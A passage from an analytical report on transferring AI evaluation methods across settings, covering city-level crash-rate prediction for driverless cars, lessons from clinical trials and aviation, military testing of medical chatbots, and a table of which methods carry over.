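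The basic formula treats all cities as equally relevant to one another. Jang's extension gives more weight to cities with similar streets, numbers of pedestrians and human crash records. It scores the similarity of each pair of cities from 0 to 1. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, while Los Angeles and San Francisco score 0.54.

As a simplified example, suppose San Francisco is the only city with a record, and its crash rate is twice the average. The method then predicts that a city with similarity s to San Francisco will have 2^s times the average rate, so San Francisco's mileage counts for less where conditions are less alike. The prediction for Boston is 2^0.87, or 1.83 times the average. For a city as similar to San Francisco as Los Angeles is, it is 2^0.54, or 1.45 times the average. For a city with no similarity, the prediction is the average rate.

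Weighting cities by similarity is sensible, but it has not yet improved predictions. Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Using one rate everywhere did very badly. Weighting by similarity did slightly worse than treating all cities as equally related, though four cities are too few to settle which is better. In his simulations, which assume that his similarity scores are right, about 12 cities are needed to show reliably that the scores beat a simpler measure of similarity.

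The forecasts for new cities also need care. The central estimate for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a range from 0.14 to 8.28, and the estimates for Miami and Denver are even lower. All three are well below the lowest rate in the table, probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which his model estimates as a sixfold increase for the main version. Including it would raise Boston's estimate to about 7.2, close to San Francisco's own rate, so an insurer who relied on 1.18 would expect far too few crashes.

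A software update also changes the conditions, but about 99% of the records come from one software version, so the data can't show how much to discount the miles Waymo drove before an update.

### Drugs, aircraft and cars

Schwartz and Waters compare most AI evaluation to a clinical trial, in which researchers test a compound under controlled conditions. They argue that AI also needs something like epidemiology, to follow what happens once many people use a system in different places. Dave and colleagues credit mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting with keeping information reliable in clinical trials and aviation. AI evaluators can borrow all of these because they are procedures, and regulators have already adapted some, as with NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

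The comparison is limited because a general chatbot differs from the products these other tests cover. A drug company sells the same compound that it tested, for stated conditions and at stated doses. An aircraft maker certifies a design within limits on weight and speed, and a crash test applies to every car built to the same design. A general chatbot has no such limits on its use. A developer that wanted to cover 20 tasks in 10 languages with 5 groups of users would have 1,000 combinations to test. If each needed a trial with 320 people in each of two arms, as the biology trial would have needed to detect a doubling, the developer would have to recruit 640,000 people. It could test a few combinations and assume that the rest are similar, but it needs to find out whether that assumption is true. It would also face the same problem after the next update.

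*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that old evidence stays valid. All eight hold less well for AI agents. An agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it, and this applies to an office assistant as much as to a military system.

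Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims and stating the conditions under which evidence expires. For example, a hospital might accept a chatbot trial as evidence only for adults who write in English, and only until the developer changes the model or its instructions. This seems a practical way to keep using trials of products that change, but it could become a formality if every update triggered an expiry and nobody had time to retest.

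The older industries' methods are still a good guide for products that do only one job. Software that reads mammograms, for example, has a fixed task and numbered versions, so a hospital can treat a new version much as a regulator would treat a changed device.

Limits on acceptable risk are harder to carry over. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power, based on risks that people already accept in daily life. That number can't be reused for AI, because it depends on what people gain from electricity and how many are exposed to the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West want public institutions, not AI companies, to set the limits for AI, and that process could carry over. They also reject average human performance as a safety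 standard, because AI fails in different ways from people. The comparison still seems useful for driverless cars, where the usual alternative is a human driver, but it would be a poor standard for software that controls a reactor.

### Civilian and military testing

Much of civilian risk analysis has military roots. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the first formal risk analyses to American nuclear researchers in the Cold War, including Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb before turning to nuclear power. They also cite MIL-STD-882, the US military's safety standard, under which engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from the rest. The military counterpart of a realistic trial before release is operational testing, in which soldiers try out new equipment. Red teaming also has military origins.

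Benchmarks and public red teaming have moved in the opposite direction. The US Defense Department worked with Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that helped run Singapore's test for cultural bias, to examine chatbots for military medicine. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Without the number of attempts or the severity of the findings, that total doesn't show how dangerous the models were. The department plans to turn the findings into reusable test sets, which would be a kind of benchmark.

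Summarising notes is much the same job in a military hospital as in a civilian one, so the evaluation methods carried over fairly easily. They are harder to carry over to combat. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), it is difficult to generalise from particular tests because small changes in input can alter a model's output and systems change quickly. It advises testers to join a project early and to test with the mission in mind. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the American defence think tank CNAS, adds that technical scores may not track performance in operations, and recommends revising the measures as missions change.

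Khlaaf and Myers West worry that AI companies have kept terms such as "red teaming" and "safety case" but weakened the methods behind them, and that military buyers may rely on the results. They argue the point but don't measure how often this happens. The lack of agreed practices for AI red teaming gives their concern some support.

Suppose an army wants to use a civilian hospital's medical chatbot at a field hospital. The army could keep the random assignment, the format of the logs and the method for checking the judge. It would need a new list of hazards, covering blast injuries, drug shortages and lost network connections. It would also have to repeat the user trial with medics under time pressure, comparing those who use the chatbot with those who use the printed guides they already carry.

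The threat model would need the most work, because an enemy might spend months trying to corrupt the drug database. A low success rate per attempt would offer little protection against an enemy who can keep trying. The enemy may also have better attacks than the civilian red team used, so the army's red team would have to measure the success rate again.

### What to keep and what to repeat

The ratings in the last column are judgements about how well the evidence supports reusing each method in a new setting.

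| Method | What carries over | What to repeat locally | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmarks | Hazard categories and scoring rules | Prompts that fit the local language, law and customs | Moderate: ten languages, but only two models |
| AI judges | The method of checking a judge against people | Rates of missed harms and false alarms in each language | Fairly strong that accuracy varies, weaker on why |
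| Red teaming | Format of the threat model, logs and retests | Attackers' goals, skills, access and number of tries | Weak: exercises differ too much to compare |
| Controlled experiments | Random assignment, control groups and sample-size formulas | Participants, tasks and the alternatives people already use | Strong for the procedure, weak for any one result |
| Silent trials and hospital validation | Shared definitions and plan of analysis | Retraining, alarm threshold and share of correct alarms | Fairly strong: four health systems, though all in the United States |
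| Harm rates in use | Rules for counting events and exposure | Local exposure and comparison rate, with less weight on old or dissimilar records | Moderate that rates differ between cities, weak for weighting by similarity |
| Incident reports | Known faults and their causes | A check for the same fault in the local version and conditions | Good for showing that a fault is possible, weak for its frequency |
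| Expert estimates and risk models | The steps from hazard to harm | Probabilities, severity and the adversary's likely response | Weak: few estimates have been compared with events |
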